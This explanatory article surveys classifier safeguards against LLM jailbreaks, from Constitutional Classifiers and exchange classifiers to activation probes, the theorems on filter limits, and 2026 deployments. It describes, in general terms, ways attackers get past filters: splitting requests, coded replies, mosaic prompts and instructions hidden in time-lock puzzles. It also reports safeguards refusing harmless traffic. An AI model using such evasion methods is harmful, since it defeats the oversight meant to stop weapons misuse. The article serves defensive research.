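A checker that judges meaning needs examples of many kinds of harmful request in many forms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) generated these examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden subjects. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with scaling up production of restricted chemicals.

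A language model without safety training wrote requests on these subjects, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers then had models translate and paraphrase these texts and combine them with known jailbreaks. This directly addresses mismatched generalization, because the training data contain the same request in many forms. When a new threat appears, developers can add rules and generate more data.

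Anthropic's system had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic also trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code or to make the reply unreadable without the request, so it could stop some disguises without decoding them.

The output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. Its training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

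where $y$ is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm after $t$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy, BCE, is $-\log p_t$ for a harmful reply and $-\log(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one. $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from an ordinary language model. With a prediction at every token, the service can stop a reply partway through.

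Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most requests about a subject. A person without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon, so an attack that gets only one answer is much less useful.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and nobody got more than six answered in about the same detail. One apparent success came from a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

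The prototype refused too many harmless requests for general use. A later version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, which was much stricter than this later version.

### Reading the reply together with the request

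Cunningham and colleagues report that later testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces to get past the input classifier, and they could have the model disguise its reply to get past the output classifier, though such disguises made its answers less accurate.

The output classifier could miss coded answers because it read the reply without the request. Suppose a reader asks the reading-club assistant to call each suspect by the name of a flower and then say who did it. "It was the tulip" doesn't identify the culprit to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request and so can work out what the flower names mean.

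The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. This helps against splitting too, because the model often joins the fragments in its reply. Cunningham and colleagues reused their input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so the checks took about 50% more compute.

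To reduce the cost, they built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier for a decision. If the two classifiers cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the small one passes on a share $f$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so together they used about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the large one on all traffic. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one leads only to another check, but any attack it misses never reaches the large classifier. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer classifier and more efficient software would have reduced compute threefold without a cascade.

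### Using the chat model's own activations

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe that reads the chat model's activations as the model writes its reply. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. In an example using the open model Gemma 3, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

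A probe may also avoid the need for parity. If the chat model decodes a message, its activations should contain some trace of the result, which a probe might detect without doing any decoding. But the trace may be too weak to detect. In Frank's experiments with small models, a cipher greatly weakened the signal that normally leads to a refusal.

Training such a probe is harder than it sounds, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two replies about a novel might open with the same plot summary before only one of them names the murderer. An ordinary loss would teach the probe to give the shared summary a 50% chance of harm, although the summary is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position by how harmful the probe judged it to be:

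$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\left(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A position with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The probe can therefore give the plot summary a low score without a large penalty, even when the complete reply is harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a heavy penalty, as it should, because one alarm stops the reply. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

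On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the probe made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, combining it with the larger one worked better than combining the two classifiers. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores to determine whether to block.

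A defence can also use activations to alter a reply instead of blocking it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares a model's activations for a request with and without a jailbreak template, then shifts them towards the version without the template. On four small open models, this protected better against unfamiliar attacks, including payload splitting, than a similar method without sparse features. But safer settings generally made the models worse at following instructions, which fits the idea of competing objectives.

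### What the attack tests found

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for serious vulnerabilities in four systems. An attack counted as one if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost of checks, relative to first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
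| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt was roughly half as high with the exchange classifier, but the counts are so small that the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts and lowers that probability to about 4%. This is reasonable but not strong evidence that the newer designs are more robust, especially since attackers build on their earlier attempts, which means the attempts are not independent. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions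 changed during the programme.

The search times also suggest that the newer designs are harder to attack. Against the older design, attackers found four strategies that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one such strategy against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. About 1,700 hours of testing produced no such strategy against the final system, and its single serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

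The paid testers found no attack on the cascade that drew nearly fully detailed answers to every question, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A system can therefore withstand hundreds of thousands of attempts and still have a weakness that more skilled attackers can find, and this could also be true of the final system.

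Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system, which refused 0.05% of harmless traffic, with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains a small part of that improvement. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone.

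At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system would flag 500 exchanges in every million. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to obtain weapons information, at most 10 of those 500 flags would be correct, so even a system that flags very few exchanges can produce mostly false alarms.

### What filters cannot guarantee

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved that a filter can't reliably judge replies by their meaning if users may have private codes. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that a harmful text remains harmful in code if the recipient can decode it. Any innocent-looking reply, such as "The tulips are in bloom", could then stand for a harmful one in some code.

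If $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all possible replies of up to $n$ tokens and $P$ the set that the filter may allow, the theorem states that

$$P \in \{\emptyset, \Sigma^n\}$$

The filter must either block everything or allow everything.

The proof depends on the filter not knowing the code. In practice, a user usually has to explain the code to the model, and an exchange classifier can read that explanation. The classifier can also block any request for a coded reply. The model may also fail to apply a complicated code accurately, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that access to software tools would help it.

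For filters on requests, Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem to give a formal basis to Kang and colleagues' argument about prompts that act like programs. The theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and input length. A filter also doesn't have to analyse every program if it can refuse those it can't classify, though it becomes less useful the more it refuses.

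An attacker can avoid codes by splitting a task across separate conversations, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. For example, if a model won't name the murderer in a novel, a reader could ask in one conversation who inherits the house and in another who attends the wedding in the last chapter, then work out the murderer from the answers. Each reply is acceptable by itself, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time has nothing to flag. But the attacker must know how to combine the answers, which limits how much a novice could gain. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

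Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem close to the parity principle in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model that runs for long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't solve it or even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. If the filter must not block innocent prompts, it has to let the harmful one through.

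The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter can't read the model's internals. Ball and colleagues prove that filtering fails for a model they construct for the proof, not for every model. They accept that this model's behavior is contrived but argue that cryptographic weaknesses have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them. They also extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, using hidden patterns that survive the rewriting.

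A filter on the reply could still stop the attack if the answer is recognisably harmful. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters also have a limit, even when they run longer than the model, but it applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to identify, at least in plain language.

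They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that no external filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. The theorems don't rule out filters that stop most attacks on a particular model, or probes that read its activations.

### Safeguards in late 2026

Leading developers now combine classifiers with limits on who can use a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers it instead, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

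These classifiers were at first far more intrusive than the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched in June, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can include many exchanges and the classifiers covered much more than weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

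According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks alone doesn't show this, because blocks would fall whether the classifier became more accurate or more permissive.

Developers can also add a classifier for a particular attack after discovering it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique that led to earlier US export controls "in over 99% of cases". A high block rate on a known technique gives little indication of how the classifier would handle a new one.

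Anthropic also proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK reports that the criteria include how much capability an attacker gains and how broadly. Unlike a plain success rate, such a scale would distinguish an attack that obtains one mildly useful answer from a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other safeguards caught 90% of the remaining 8.5%, fewer than 1% of all requests would get through. But the disguises that get past the model's refusals may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect, which would make the combined protection weaker.

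OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards use information from several conversations, and it is more cautious with accounts that seem risky. Both measures could help against mosaic prompts. But OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate users' work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Government testers sometimes get much more access than a customer or a paid attacker. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute had access to unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the safety monitors when it searched for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could find weaknesses in one layer that another would normally hide.
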